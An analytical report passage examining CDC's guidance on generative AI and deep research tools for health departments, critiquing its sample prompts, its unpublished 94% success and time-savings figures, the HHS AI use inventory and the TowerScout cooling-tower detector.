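An expert also needs to define "exposed." CDC's measles advisory says the virus can stay infectious in the air for up to two hours, but San Bernardino County Department of Public Health's *Measles Quicksheet* (2026) says there is little evidence of transmission more than 60 minutes after the infectious person leaves. Iowa HHS advises that schools where pupils change classrooms will probably have to treat everyone as exposed. Depending on the definition, either one class or every unvaccinated child in the building might have to stay home.

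A comparison of statutes would miss some gaps. In West Texas, according to *Notes from the Field*, the 21-day exclusion did not cover homeschooled children or those in unaccredited private schools, so measles could keep spreading among them.

### Writing the prompt

CDC advises departments to define the scope and the desired format, supply a template, and split a complex task into smaller prompts, with data retrieval before analysis. It suggests answering the tool's follow-up questions before a full run, and perhaps polishing the prompt in an ordinary chatbot first. Departments should also plan for expert review and save their prompts and outputs. For the county, a first prompt might read:

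> For Arizona, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Texas and West Virginia, find the statutes and rules in force on 1 December 2026 that govern keeping pupils without measles immunity out of school during an outbreak. Make a table with one row per state, showing who decides, which pupils stay out, what triggers the exclusion and how long it lasts. Quote the exact words and link to the official text. List any other provision that may conflict. Write "not found" where you find nothing. Do not state whether exclusion is lawful.

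Asking for conflicting provisions could lead the model to Idaho's second law, though it might still miss it. Allowing "Not found" as an answer gives the model an alternative to filling a gap with a guess. Once the lawyer has corrected the table, the county could use a second prompt to look for patterns across the states. The county should save the prompts so a colleague can repeat the search, along with copies of the official pages, since those change.

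CDC's sample requests are looser than its advice. One combines at least four tasks in a single run, covering the history of treaties with Tribal Nations across the United States, current collaborations, the nations' health needs and best practices for building trust. In a footnote, CDC tells departments to consult tribal partners when research involves Indigenous communities. Another sample is for a summary of outbreak news along with "local sentiment", and a third is for a one- to two-page piece on the value of rapid risk assessments. CDC calls its suggested uses illustrative, and the samples show the range of uses well enough, but a department would do better to follow the advice than to copy the samples.

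### The five principles

CDC's five principles apply to any use of deep research. Mission alignment means tying the work to a public health goal, which for the county is advising the legislature. Human oversight means that a qualified reviewer verifies sources, facts and conclusions, and that a person is accountable for the final product. To meet the scientific integrity principle, the county would have to mark Idaho as disputed and give the date of its search.

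Health departments should disclose when AI has contributed to something public or significant, so a published comparison should carry a note. Under security and privacy, non-public data may go only into a system the agency has approved, with explicit authorisation and a review. This is slightly more permissive than the warning about sensitive data, because an approved system could in principle handle such data.

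### The legal prompt

CDC's sample legal prompt conflicts with the agency's own advice on legal decisions. In it, CDC asks the tool to review an agreement and "decide whether it is impermissible for CDC to agree to certain terms", which is clearly a legal judgement.

The purpose printed beside the prompt is milder, which is to identify legal considerations and highlight areas that usually need a lawyer's review. Together, the two lines describe a sensible process in which the tool lists possible problems and counsel decides. The prompt names CDC rather than a health department, so CDC staff probably wrote it for their own use and had government lawyers who could review the results. Asking for a definite answer may even help a lawyer by providing a specific claim to check.

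A county that copies the prompt gets the verdict without that arrangement. If the answer is a confident list of acceptable and unacceptable terms, a busy contracts officer may not see why a lawyer should repeat the work. The county could instead use the stated purpose as its prompt, since it already has a blank for the type of agreement. The county should also check whether the agreement is confidential before uploading it.

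The sample prompt on laboratory testing has a similar mismatch. CDC's stated purpose calls for expert quality review, but the prompt does not mention an expert. It includes an instruction to make an analysis "CLIA compliant", meaning it meets the federal rules for clinical laboratories.

### Literature synthesis and comprehensive review

CDC recommends deep research tools for literature synthesis but warns that they do not replace "the depth or rigor of a traditional literature review". It does not explain when a traditional review is needed. The most useful test is probably whether the conclusion depends on having found every relevant study.

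If the epidemiologist wants to know whether anyone has studied shorter quarantines, finding one good simulation is enough, and missing a second does little harm. But to show that there is little evidence for something, as in San Bernardino County's statement about transmission after 60 minutes, a researcher has to search thoroughly enough that they would probably have found the evidence if it existed. That usually involves several databases, a written search strategy and fixed rules for including studies. A tool that cannot read subscription journals is poorly suited to this kind of search.

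CDC's distinction is sound, though CDC doesn't state it outright. Its recommendation also refers to "emerging health threats", where there may be few studies to review and an early overview can be useful. The county should call such an overview a preliminary search and avoid the phrase "no evidence" in it. CDC's sample prompt on norovirus research needs the same care. It asks the tool to identify the chemical reagents used in a set of laboratory studies, and the answer could easily omit studies behind paywalls.

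### What "transparent reasoning" can show

The Idaho row also shows the limits of what CDC calls "transparent reasoning". Suppose the model writes that school boards may exclude exposed pupils who are not immune, and cites the section on school boards. The activity history shows that the model opened both Idaho laws and the EdNews story.

The model might have considered the medical freedom law and concluded that an exposed child is not "healthy". It might have opened the law but not used the last subsection. Or it might have taken its conclusion from the news story and cited the law afterwards. The list of pages and the link in the report would be the same in each case. If the tool also displays a written explanation, that is more text from the same model, and it may describe how the model reached its answer, but its plausibility doesn't prove that it does.

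CDC's principle on human oversight, in which it asks reviewers to verify sources, facts and conclusions, is better than its description of the tools. Checking sources catches fabricated citations, to works that do not exist, and checking facts catches unsupported ones, to real works that do not back the claim. The Idaho sentence would pass both checks and could still be wrong, so the reviewer also has to verify its conclusion by working through the legal reasoning independently.

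CDC is comparing deep research with "traditional chatbots". A chatbot that answers from memory and provides no links gives a reviewer much less to check. CDC's description of deep research as "transparent" is accurate if the word means only that a reader can see where the tool looked.

### Is the department ready?

The companion guide, on generative AI in general, starts a step earlier, with whether a department should adopt these tools yet. CDC describes generative AI there as a drafting aid, "not an authority". Its signs of readiness are:

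- The department has identified productivity gains that serve its mission.
- It has the staff and resources to monitor and oversee the work.
- It can buy secure tools that comply with the rules.
- Its leaders support adoption.
- It has clear uses in mind, with outcomes it can measure.
- Its existing governance can take on the review of AI.

CDC's signs that a department is not ready are largely the reverse of its signs of readiness. They include no clear governance structure, unresolved legal or privacy concerns, too few people to check outputs, and no training in place. CDC also lists missing support from leaders or key partners, high-risk uses without safeguards, and a timeline too short for proper review. It does not say how many of these signs should stop a department from going ahead. A shortage of people to check outputs is the hardest to work around, because CDC assumes throughout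 its advice on deep research that someone will check them.

The guide then sets out five steps for adoption:

1. **Engage leaders and other key staff**, including those in IT, legal, privacy and communications.
2. **Get access to secure tools.** CDC suggests starting with products authorised under FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets the security of cloud services, or with tools available through HHS or state purchasing.
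3. **Write a policy** that sets out approved uses, prohibited uses and what staff must review. CDC points to its own principles and to advice from the Kansas Health Institute.
4. **Train staff**, including in deep research, and let them learn from colleagues.
5. **Monitor use and share the results.**

CDC probably means that a department should have training and a policy in place before staff use the tools for real work. Taken literally, its lists and steps are circular, because a department without training or a governance structure is not ready to adopt, but training and a policy are the third and fourth steps of adoption. The county could try its measles prompt on its own state's law first, since its attorney already knows the correct answer.

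## CDC's own study of deep research and its estimates of time saved

CDC's advice on deep research draws largely on its 2025 trial of OpenAI's tool, and its advice on generative AI in general draws largely on its experience running a staff chatbot since early 2024. The agency has released one result from the trial and a few figures for the chatbot, but it does not appear to have published the study behind either.

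### The 94% figure

HHS's 2025 inventory of AI uses includes an entry on CDC's pilot of Deep Research. According to the entry, quoted in FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*, an internal study found that "94% of prompts resulted in successful, high-quality reports". The tool finished most of those reports within 30 minutes.

CDC's other public statements about the trial only describe it. In the guide for health departments, CDC calls it an "internal exploratory evaluation". Rogers lists the partnership with OpenAI as a highlight but gives no results. Hoppe told FedScoop that the trial was a long study and that CDC then began deploying the tool where it had worked. CDC lists suitable and unsuitable tasks but gives no score for any of them.

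The 94% success rate seems high given Hoppe's account, which describes "so many places" where the tool worked but also places where it fell short. Staff may have mostly given it tasks that suited it. Or "successful" may have been a fairly lenient standard, which a report could meet by being complete, on topic and well organised. CDC left the number out of its guide, so a county official who reads only the guide won't mistake it for an accuracy rate.

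*OpenAI launches “Deep Research,” an agent to automate complex online research tasks* (Buntz, 2025) reports that, in OpenAI's own test at launch, the agent passed nearly 20% of low-complexity queries and struggled with more economically valuable ones. The tasks differed from CDC's, and OpenAI has since changed the product, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they are far enough apart that neither means much unless readers know the tasks and how the answers were marked.

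The 30-minute result shows only that the product runs at about the speed OpenAI advertised. Subtracting it from the three to four hours of a typical staff deep dive would overstate the time saved, because it leaves out the time staff spend writing the prompt and checking the report. If an epidemiologist spends 20 minutes on the prompt and two hours checking the report, she saves about an hour on a three-and-a-half-hour job, assuming she does something else while the tool runs. She saves nothing if the checking takes more than about three hours.

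### What CDC has not disclosed

The six sample prompts in the guide offer the best available clue to what staff tested. Rogers describes them as use cases from CDC, and some are too odd for anyone to have invented them as teaching examples. The legal one, for instance, tells the model to "pretend" that a draft agreement is final. If they are typical, the trial covered a wide range of subjects, which makes the missing details more important:

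- **The number of prompts.** Fifteen successes out of 16 would round to 94%, and so would 470 out of 500. With 47 out of 50, the usual 95% margin of error would run from about 84% to 98%. With 470 out of 500, it would run from about 92% to 96%. Hoppe's word "long" suggests more than a few dozen prompts, but he may have meant only that the study took months.
- **Who chose the prompts.** A random sample of questions that staff already had to answer would say something about ordinary work. Questions from enthusiastic volunteers, who had learned what the tool does well, would probably score higher.
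- **Who rated the reports.** Someone who knows protein chemistry should judge the norovirus report, and a lawyer should judge the legal one. People often use a research tool because they don't know the answer, so if each user rated their own report, many of the raters could not have spotted a mistake.
- **What counted as "successful" and "high-quality".** These could be two tests or one. A report can be clear and useful as a starting point while getting a date or a dose wrong.
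- **Whether anyone opened the citations.** A rater who reads only the report will miss an unsupported citation.
- **The comparison.** CDC has not said how often an ordinary chatbot, a rival product or a colleague with a search engine would have met the same standard. If staff working by hand would have managed 80%, then 94% is impressive. If they would have managed 99%, it is a step backwards, although perhaps a worthwhile one if it saves enough time.
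- **What went wrong in the other 6%.** A run that stops without producing a report wastes half an hour. A confident but wrong answer about whether CDC may sign an agreement could do much more damage.
- **The version of the tool.** A health department that buys deep research now will get a different product from the one CDC tried in 2025, and it may well be better.
- **OpenAI's part in the trial.** "Partnered" could mean that the company supplied accounts and technical help, or that it helped to design the test of its own product. The second would be a reason to discount the score.

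CDC could settle most of these questions in a two-page note, and nothing about the sample prompts suggests that secrecy is necessary.

### When the chatbot started

CDC has published much more about its chatbot, but the published dates refer to different milestones. In its guide to generative AI, CDC dates its adoption of the technology to 2023, when the pilots began. In an inventory entry for the chatbot, HHS lists October 2023 as the start of the project and February 2024 as the date CDC implemented the tool. Rogers also dated the broad release to staff to February 2024, according to GovCIO's *AI Drives Federal Efficiency Gains but Magnifies Existing Challenges*.

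CDC estimates on its chatbot page that the tool has freed 41,460 staff hours and saved more than $3.7 million in labour costs "to date". In its generative AI guide, however, CDC describes more than 41,000 hours as an annual saving, "based on FY25 usage". Both figures probably come from the same analysis, which GovCIO dates to June 2025. The chatbot's launch date therefore affects how to interpret the savings.

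At least three months of fiscal year 2025 remained at that point, so an annual figure must include some projection. If the total instead covers February 2024 to June 2025, the saving is about 30,000 hours a year.

### What the savings amount to

CDC puts the return on investment at 527%, or $6.27 in benefit for every dollar it spent. The two figures agree if "return" means the gain left after subtracting the cost, since $6.27 minus $1 is $5.27. The rest of the arithmetic is simple, taking CDC's "over 10,000" users as 10,000 and treating the labour savings as the whole benefit:

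| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved per user | 41,460 ÷ 10,000 | about 4.1 |
| Value of one hour | $3.7 million ÷ 41,460 | about $89 |
| Implied cost of the chatbot | $3.7 million ÷ 6.27 | about $590,000 |
| Time saved per chat, with 3 million chats | 41,460 hours ÷ 3 million | about 50 seconds |
| Time saved per chat, with 1.2 million chats | 41,460 hours ÷ 1.2 million | about 2 minutes |

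Four hours per user is a small saving. If that is an annual figure, it is about five minutes a week, and all 10,000 users together save about as much time as 20 full-time employees work in a year. The return on investment looks large mainly because the chatbot cost little.

The time saved per chat depends on which count of chats is used. CDC now reports more than 3 million chats, but its estimate of hours saved seems unchanged since June 2025, when there must have been fewer chats. With 1.2 million chats, each would have saved about two minutes. That is believable for a tool that drafts emails and fixes code, but even a little time that CDC did not count would offset much of the saving. One extra minute of checking per chat would take 20,000 hours, nearly half the total.

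The $89 hourly rate comes to about $186,000 a year for full-time work, so CDC probably counted benefits and overhead as well as pay.

The cost is harder to accept. CDC lists training and adoption among the costs it included, but if each of the 10,000 users spent one hour learning to use the chatbot, their time at $89 an hour would be worth about $890,000, more than the whole implied cost. CDC may have counted the cost of running the training but not the attendees' time, or most users may have had no training. Adding an hour for each user would cut the return from 527% to about 150%, so the chatbot would still have paid for itself.

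### How CDC reached the estimate

In a farewell post that John Curran quoted for the trade site MeriTalk, Hoppe said that CDC was the first federal agency to "commission" a study of generative AI's return on investment. CDC describes the work as an internal, unpublished analysis. In a footnote, CDC says it combined usage data, namely tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and types of task, with "industry benchmarks on time savings", estimated labour rates and several kinds of cost.

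CDC has not published the steps, but they can be roughly inferred from that list. Analysts probably sorted the chats into types, such as writing or coding, and looked up how much time other studies or companies say AI saves on each type. They would then have multiplied that time by the number of chats to get the hours saved, and multiplied those hours by a labour rate. If the logs held 1,000 coding chats and the benchmark was five minutes saved per chat, the analysts would add about 83 hours to the total.

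A calculation like this measures how much staff used the chatbot and relies on other sources for the claim that using it saved time. CDC does not mention timing its own staff with and without the chatbot. The logs would also look much the same whether an employee used an answer or discarded it. If a programmer needs six attempts to get working code, the log may contain six chats, and a simple version of the method would count time saved six times. CDC may have corrected for this, but people outside the agency cannot tell.

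CDC's list of costs also omits the time needed to check AI output. Rogers told a health technology conference that having a human in the loop "only matters" if that person has the right expertise and, above all, the time to verify the output, GovCIO reported. That time may already be subtracted from the benchmarks, but a benchmark from a software company would reflect how carefully that company's staff check their work, and a public health agency may need to be more careful.

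Still, CDC's estimate is modest by federal standards. Users of the Department of Veterans Affairs' internal chatbot report saving two to three hours a week, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026). Over 52 weeks, that is 104 to 156 hours, at least 25 times CDC's figure. Differences in the work might explain part of the gap but are unlikely to explain most of it. Veterans Affairs relied on what users said, and people can easily overestimate how much time a tool saves them. CDC used logs and benchmarks instead, and neither agency appears to have timed the work.

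The General Services Administration, which buys AI for much of the government, has not worked out how to calculate the return on chatbots either. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, called this "the big issue" and said "we know something is there", according to FedScoop's *GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions*. CDC's evidence also suggests some return, but its method is not precise enough to support a figure as exact as 527%.

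### The 4,500 grant reports

CDC's most concrete example is a team that had to analyse 4,500 quarterly reports from organisations in a national grant programme. The team used the chatbot to extract information from them, and CDC estimates that this saved 5,500 hours and $500,000 in labour. A language model should be useful for this sort of job, because the reports were unstructured and there were far too many for a small team to read closely every quarter.

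The estimate works out to about 73 minutes per report, at $91 an hour. CDC describes the material as "thousands of pages". If that means fewer than 10,000, the average report was about two pages, and 73 minutes is a generous allowance for reading it and noting what it contains. A longer coding form or a second reader could explain the extra time, but CDC doesn't mention either.

The saving also depends on what the team would have done without the chatbot. If the team would have paid people to read every report, the chatbot saved the full 5,500 hours. If they would have read only a sample of 300, it made the analysis more thorough but saved only a few hundred hours. CDC claims both benefits, describing the result as faster and "more comprehensive".

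This one project's estimated savings equal 13% of the hours CDC claims for the whole agency. CDC does not say whether the agency total includes the project. If it does, one team produced about an eighth of the savings from 10,000 users. If the agency's usage-based method gave the project far fewer hours than the team's own estimate did, one of the two methods is very inaccurate. The usage-based method might underestimate the savings from large batch jobs, in which a few long chats replace weeks of reading, or the team might have overestimated how long the work would take by hand.

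CDC also gives no error rate for the project. Two people could have estimated one by reading 100 of the reports by hand and comparing their notes with the chatbot's. This would have taken perhaps 250 hours, based on CDC's estimate of the reading time.

### What this kind of evidence can show

Internal data are useful for learning how staff choose to use a tool. CDC found that most of the chatbot's estimated savings came from creating content and writing code, so a health department could reasonably start with those uses. The three million chats also suggest that many employees find the chatbot useful enough to keep using. In the Deep Research trial, staff could learn without a comparison group which requests produced a usable draft and how much the wording of a prompt mattered.

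A user who finds an answer helpful may never discover that it was wrong. To measure accuracy, CDC would need reviewers who know the right answers or look them up, and who ideally do not know whether a person or a machine wrote the report. Outside researchers have run controlled tests of deep research tools along these lines. Judging from what CDC has published, both of its studies also failed to measure how much time users saved once the time spent checking answers is counted.

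The chatbot's savings are not evidence about agents, although CDC cites its experience with both to support AI adoption. Most chatbot tasks are short, and the user can often judge the answer at a glance or, if it is code, by running it. A deep research run returns a long report with many sources the user has never read, so checking could take up a much larger share of the time. An agent that replaces half a day of searching might save far more per task than a chatbot that shortens an email, or its report might take longer to check than the agent saves. The 41,460-hour figure doesn't show which is more likely, and it is even less informative about an agent that edits case records.

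### CDC's case for going ahead

CDC has a reasonable argument for acting on evidence like this. Health departments were asking for guidance, and some were already using generative AI. A formal study with blinded raters might have taken a year or more, and OpenAI would have replaced the product by then. CDC's staff also tried the tool on public health work, which most published benchmarks do not cover and which a small county could not test for itself. CDC says it started the chatbot with selected uses, gathered feedback and put data controls in place before opening it to everyone, which limited the harm an early mistake could do.

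Hoppe's policy of revisiting tools that fall short also suits fast-changing technology, because a single pass-or-fail study in 2025 would be out of date by now, whatever its result.

CDC hardly needed a trial to tell health departments to keep patient names out of outside systems or to have an expert check the sources. That advice would only become more important if the 94% turned out to be 60%. CDC's positive recommendations rely much more heavily on the trial. The only reason CDC gives for calling deep research "particularly well-suited" to literature synthesis and to policy and legal scans is its own evaluation.

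Speed is also a weaker excuse for withholding details of the study than for keeping it informal. CDC could have released the number of prompts and the rating criteria with the guide, along with a warning that the work was exploratory. It could still run a small timed comparison by randomly assigning half of the next 40 deep dives to the tool and recording all the time spent on each until a qualified colleague approves the result. At three to four hours each, the 20 done by hand would take 60 to 80 hours, but staff would have to do that work anyway.

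## What the federal inventory shows about AI in use at CDC

The AI use case inventory, where HHS reported the 94% figure, is also the fullest public record of CDC's AI use. A 2020 executive order required federal agencies to list their AI uses every year, and Congress later made this requirement law. HHS posted its 2025 list in late January 2026. It has 447 entries, according to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online register built from OMB's combined government-wide file. Of these, 103 are listed as CDC's.

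Each inventory entry describes a purpose, so one product can appear several times. In the 2024 inventory, HHS listed CDC's staff chatbot more than once, with a separate entry for data analysis. An agency that lists its uses separately will appear to use more AI than one that combines them.

### What goes on the list

OMB requires a separate entry for most uses of AI, whether the agency is developing, piloting or running the tool. When an agency drops a tool, it marks the entry "retired" and keeps it on the list for one more year. Agencies that are unsure whether a use counts should include it.

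OMB makes an exception for 20 common uses, which an agency may report once however many offices have them. They include writing first drafts, summarising long reports, generating code, sorting email and unlocking a phone with face recognition. If 500 CDC scientists use ChatGPT to draft memos, they add nothing to the 103. HHS publishes these common uses in a separate file, where FedScoop found a product from Elon Musk's company xAI listed for first drafts and social media posts. (A high-impact use still needs its own entry, even if it is on OMB's list of 20.)

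HHS could arguably have put Deep Research in that second file, since the tool mostly summarises sources and drafts reports. Instead, it gave the pilot its own entry, which is the only reason outsiders know about the 94%.

The federal inventory generally excludes AI that carries out basic or applied research, unless an agency intends to turn the research into a working tool or lets the AI significantly influence decisions about individuals. This exemption can greatly affect an agency's total. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 in a year, and a spokeswoman attributed the increase mainly to reporting research uses the agency used to leave out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. CDC also does a lot of research, so its total probably depends on how staff interpret the same rule.

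Agencies may withhold an entry from the public when disclosure would conflict with the law, for example if a freedom of information exemption applies. If only one detail is sensitive, they should publish the rest. OMB does not allow agencies to withhold an entry to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

On OMB's form, agencies describe the problem the AI should solve and the benefits they expect. The form has no field for results, such as how many people use the tool, how often it is wrong or what it has saved, though agencies can volunteer such figures, as HHS did for Deep Research. Each system takes up one row, whether 10,000 people use it every day or it is a trial with five users.

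### CDC's 103 uses

CDC roughly doubled its total number of AI uses in a year, though sources disagree slightly about the starting figure. Rogers gives 50 uses for fiscal year 2024, and Nextgov/FCW gives 54. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, puts the growth at 87%, which implies a starting figure of 55. Nextgov/FCW describes its 54 as deployed "to support real work". If those are the entries on the 2024 list, that description is too generous, because HHS had marked some of CDC's entries as only initiated at that point, including a project to evaluate generative AI for polio containment.

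The same analysis breaks the 2025 uses down by stage. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA* prints the breakdown as percentages, but CDC's four figures add up to 103, exactly its number of uses. The figures for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) add up to 124, and Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026) reports that NIH had 124 uses. The numbers are almost certainly counts:

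| Agency | Pre-deployment | Pilot | Deployed | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | 29 | 31 | 35 | 8 | 103 |
| NIH | 35 | 21 | 48 | 20 | 124 |
| Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services | 40 | 14 | 16 | 3 | 73 |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 13 | 12 | 42 | 0 | 67 |

CDC had 35 AI uses in regular operation at the end of 2025, about a third of the number it advertises. Another 60, or 58% of the total, were in development or on trial, almost the same share as across the government.

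By these counts, 117 of the 367 AI uses at the four agencies are in pre-deployment. Fierce Healthcare reports that most are, which is true only if pilots are included. CDC added the most uses, about 48, compared with 42 at NIH. Fierce Healthcare also credits CDC with the "greatest relative growth," but the FDA's uses grew faster, by 148%.

The think tank warns that some increases may "reflect new reporting requirements rather than new deployments". Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies government AI at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that the government-wide rise came from better reporting, real new uses and NASA. CDC did take on some new tools that year, when it gave staff ChatGPT and tried Deep Research. It is unclear how many of the other new entries describe older work.

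### The agentic entries

FedScoop reported that almost 10% of CDC's AI uses were agentic, which means nine or ten entries, and that they made up about a third of the agentic uses at HHS. That would put the department's agentic total near 30. CDC has less than a quarter of HHS's AI uses overall, so it has adopted agents faster than the rest of the department, or at least labels its uses as agentic more often.

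OMB's reporting instructions define AI but not agentic AI, so the people filling in the form had to decide what counted as agentic. A year earlier, the inventories of the entire federal government listed only a handful of systems described as AI agents. Agents improved a lot in 2025, but vendors also began to call many more products agents.

FedScoop describes only one of CDC's agentic entries, the pilot of OpenAI's Deep Research. HHS says the tool is meant to help the agency process large volumes of research and data. The label "pilot" was probably out of date by March, when Hoppe described the tool as partly deployed.

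The important question for the strategy is how many of the other eight or nine agents can change a record or send a message. FedScoop's coverage describes no CDC agent that does either. It describes two agents elsewhere in HHS, one for freedom of information requests and one that answers NIH staff's questions about ethics rules, but neither had reached the pilot stage.

None of CDC's 103 uses carries OMB's high-impact label.

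### TowerScout

CDC's best-documented AI system is TowerScout, which searches aerial images for cooling towers. These towers, often on rooftops, cool a building by evaporating water. If *Legionella* bacteria grow inside one, its fans can spread them across a neighbourhood and cause an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a pneumonia that kills about one patient in ten. Investigators then have to find every tower near the cases, test it and have it cleaned. Most US cities keep no register of towers, so staff search aerial images by eye.

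*Automated cooling tower detection through deep learning for Legionnaires’ disease outbreak investigations* (Wong, Segura and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team from CDC and the University of California, Berkeley, built and tested the system. The team trained it on 2,051 images containing 7,292 labelled towers. To add variety, they made some of the images by pasting towers onto pictures of Atlanta, Chicago and Houston.

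TowerScout uses two models. The first scans an image and gives each object it detects a probability of being a tower. The system discards objects below 25% and accepts those at 65% or above. It crops the objects in between from the image and passes them to the second model, which classifies each one as a tower or not.

The team tested TowerScout on 548 images that were not in its training data. In New York and Philadelphia, the main sources of its training images, it found 95% of the visible cooling towers, and 90% of the objects it flagged were cooling towers. Its training data had no images from Boston or Athens, Georgia. In Boston, it found 92% of the towers, but only 81% of its flags were correct. In Athens, it found 53 of 61 towers. Its false alarms included water towers and patio umbrellas. It also flagged a few cooling towers that the people labelling the images had missed.

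The researchers compared TowerScout's speed with that of four epidemiologists on 45 blocks of Manhattan. The epidemiologists took 84 minutes on average, while TowerScout took 7.6 seconds, making it more than 600 times faster. All four epidemiologists were among the paper's authors, which isn't ideal, but working slowly could not explain a difference that large.

TowerScout's speed advantage shrinks once a person checks its results, which Wong and colleagues say is still necessary. It flagged 351 possible towers in those blocks. At three seconds each, checking them would take about 18 minutes, making the whole job nearly five times faster than searching by hand. That is still a big improvement during an outbreak, and the checker doesn't need to be an expert searcher. The four epidemiologists were also an imperfect standard, since their counts for the same blocks ranged from 269 to 375.

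CDC's public claims about speed are more modest. *AI's Role in Stopping Legionnaires' Disease* says TowerScout cut search time from four hours to five minutes, or 98%, and saves more than 280 hours a year. At nearly four hours saved per search, that is about 70 searches a year. Wong and colleagues counted at least 24 outbreak investigations in 12 states over almost three years, or roughly eight a year, so either each investigation needed several searches or much of the saving came from other work. Los Angeles County, for example, used TowerScout to map its towers before any outbreak.

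The 280 hours are less than 1% of what CDC claims for its chatbot, but hours are a poor measure of this tool because its value lies in cleaning the right tower a day sooner. CDC says this means "fewer infections, and saved lives", which is plausible, though Wong and colleagues measured only speed and accuracy.

### Other named systems

CDC has published much weaker evidence for its other named systems. Its *Using AI To Improve Public Health Efficiency and Response Readiness* describes Clinical Narratives, which pulls diagnoses, medications and symptoms from doctors' free-text notes. CDC says the tool increased "the accuracy and speed" of this work by 80% over a baseline. A single percentage for both is hard to interpret. If accuracy rose by 80%, baseline accuracy can't have been above 56%, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

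NewsScape uses language models to extract information about health threats from news stories, and can process about 8,000 articles a day. CDC attributes that figure, and the 98% for TowerScout, to its own unpublished studies. It does not say how many real outbreaks NewsScape detects or how many false alarms it raises. FedScoop's *CDC’s Travis Hoppe on advancing AI fluency across the agency*, a summary of an interview, reports that Hoppe also named FluScout, which predicts flu hotspots, as a key system, but gives no results for it.

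### Why TowerScout's record does not carry over to agents

CDC cites its work on Legionnaires' disease as one of its AI successes. The system used in that work has little in common with CDC's agents, so its success is weak evidence that the agents will work too, though a reader of the strategy could easily take it that way.

TowerScout follows a fixed procedure. It takes in an image and returns boxes marking possible towers, and it can't change where it looks or what it looks for. If it mistakes a patio umbrella for a tower, the error doesn't affect its results for the next roof. A deep research tool chooses its own searches, so an early mistake can misdirect the rest of the run. For example, if the tool misidentifies which law applies to a school in its third step, it may spend the next ten steps reading the wrong statute.

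The right answer is also much easier to establish for a tower than for a research report. Someone can label every tower in an image in advance and count the hits and misses, while experts may disagree about what a report should conclude, as they do about Idaho's school exclusion rules. An investigator can also judge a flagged roof in seconds, far faster than checking a cited study.

TowerScout's accuracy did not fully carry over even to the same task in another city. False alarms rose from about 10% of its flags in New York to 19% in Boston. Its score on cooling towers is therefore no guide to how well another tool writes literature reviews.

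CDC's way of testing TowerScout might also work for a deep research tool. Agency staff tested the system on places that were not in its training data, timed people on the same task and published the mistakes.

### Critics of the HHS inventory

HHS's 2025 list leaves out the identifier that normally marks each entry. In the 2024 list, the *TowerScout* entry has the code HHS-CDC-00050, so anyone could follow the system from year to year even if CDC renamed it. Readers of the 2025 list have to match entries by name and description, which makes it hard to tell which of CDC's 103 uses are new. OMB allows agencies to remove the identifier column from the public version, but leaving it in would have taken HHS almost no effort.

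Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, complained to FedScoop about "many, many fields that are left blank" or marked as sensitive. He was most concerned about missing privacy impact assessments. HHS said where to find the assessment for only one of its entries. For the rest, it gave no link, said the assessment was forthcoming, or said it was not public. Some entries, such as TowerScout, which is used to examine roofs, don't need an assessment. But in a health department with 447 AI uses, far more than one must need it.

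The inventory provides even less information when few uses are labeled high-impact, because OMB requires answers about testing, monitoring and fail-safes only for deployed uses with that label. CDC had no such uses, so it did not have to answer those questions for any of its systems. HHS gave the label to two of its uses; at the government-wide rate of 12%, it would have given it to about 55. Wirtschafter called the "principal basis" test "extremely narrow as a definition".

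TowerScout shows how much the label depends on judgement. In 2024 HHS classed it as neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting, the labels OMB used then. That is defensible because people check the towers it flags, but they may not search again for those it misses. In Boston it missed 53 of 631 towers, and a missed tower could go on infecting people.

Labeling a use high-impact would not guarantee full disclosure. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the high-impact uses deployed across the government lacked some required information about risk.

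The list also grew while HHS was firing thousands of employees. At NIH, the number of AI uses rose from 82 to 124 as the staff shrank by more than 4,000, Federal News Network reported. At least two HHS entries, both from its Office for Civil Rights, list a staff shortage as a reason for using AI. Wirtschafter called that shortage a problem "maybe of their own making", and Venzke warned that AI cannot replace all human decisions. Quinn Anex-Ries, the policy analyst who had questioned the "principal basis" wording, doubted that the department had prepared to manage 65% more AI uses.

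The figures don't show that AI replaced anyone, at CDC or elsewhere. The more practical worry is that an agency with fewer employees has fewer people to check what its AI produces.

Wirtschafter also praised HHS, telling FedScoop that its inventory was among the more detailed for 2025 in describing each use and the problem it addresses. She added that the public can ask about the Office for Civil Rights' staffing only because HHS disclosed it. She is right about that, and HHS faces these criticisms partly because it published enough to criticise. Several of the gaps also stem from OMB, which made the identifiers optional to publish and asks for a privacy link only "if publicly available". HHS is more responsible for the high-impact labels, since it made those decisions itself.

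The inventory is good evidence that CDC has or plans to have a tool, because an agency has little reason to invent an entry. A missing entry is weaker evidence that CDC lacks a tool, because of the research exemption, the separate file for common uses and the entries an agency may withhold. For instance, HHS's RealFood.gov website sends visitors with health questions to xAI's chatbot Grok, but FedScoop found no entry for that use. The inventory also may not show how well a tool works. The 2024 entry for TowerScout lists its speed, about 600 times that of a manual search, but not its error rate, which Wong and colleagues report.

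### The 2026 inventory

HHS had apparently not published its 2026 inventory by early December. The 2025 edition was late because a 43-day government shutdown led the administration to move the deadline from 2 December to 28 January. Every figure here therefore describes CDC before it released its strategy in March and can't show what the strategy has changed.

The most useful information in the next edition of the inventory will be what happened to CDC's 31 pilots. If CDC has deployed some and retired others, it has probably been choosing between them on some basis, even if it doesn't publish its criteria. If nearly all of them are still pilots, or nearly all have gone into use, there would be reason to doubt that the pilots' results have much effect on CDC's decisions.

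## Controlled tests of deep research tools

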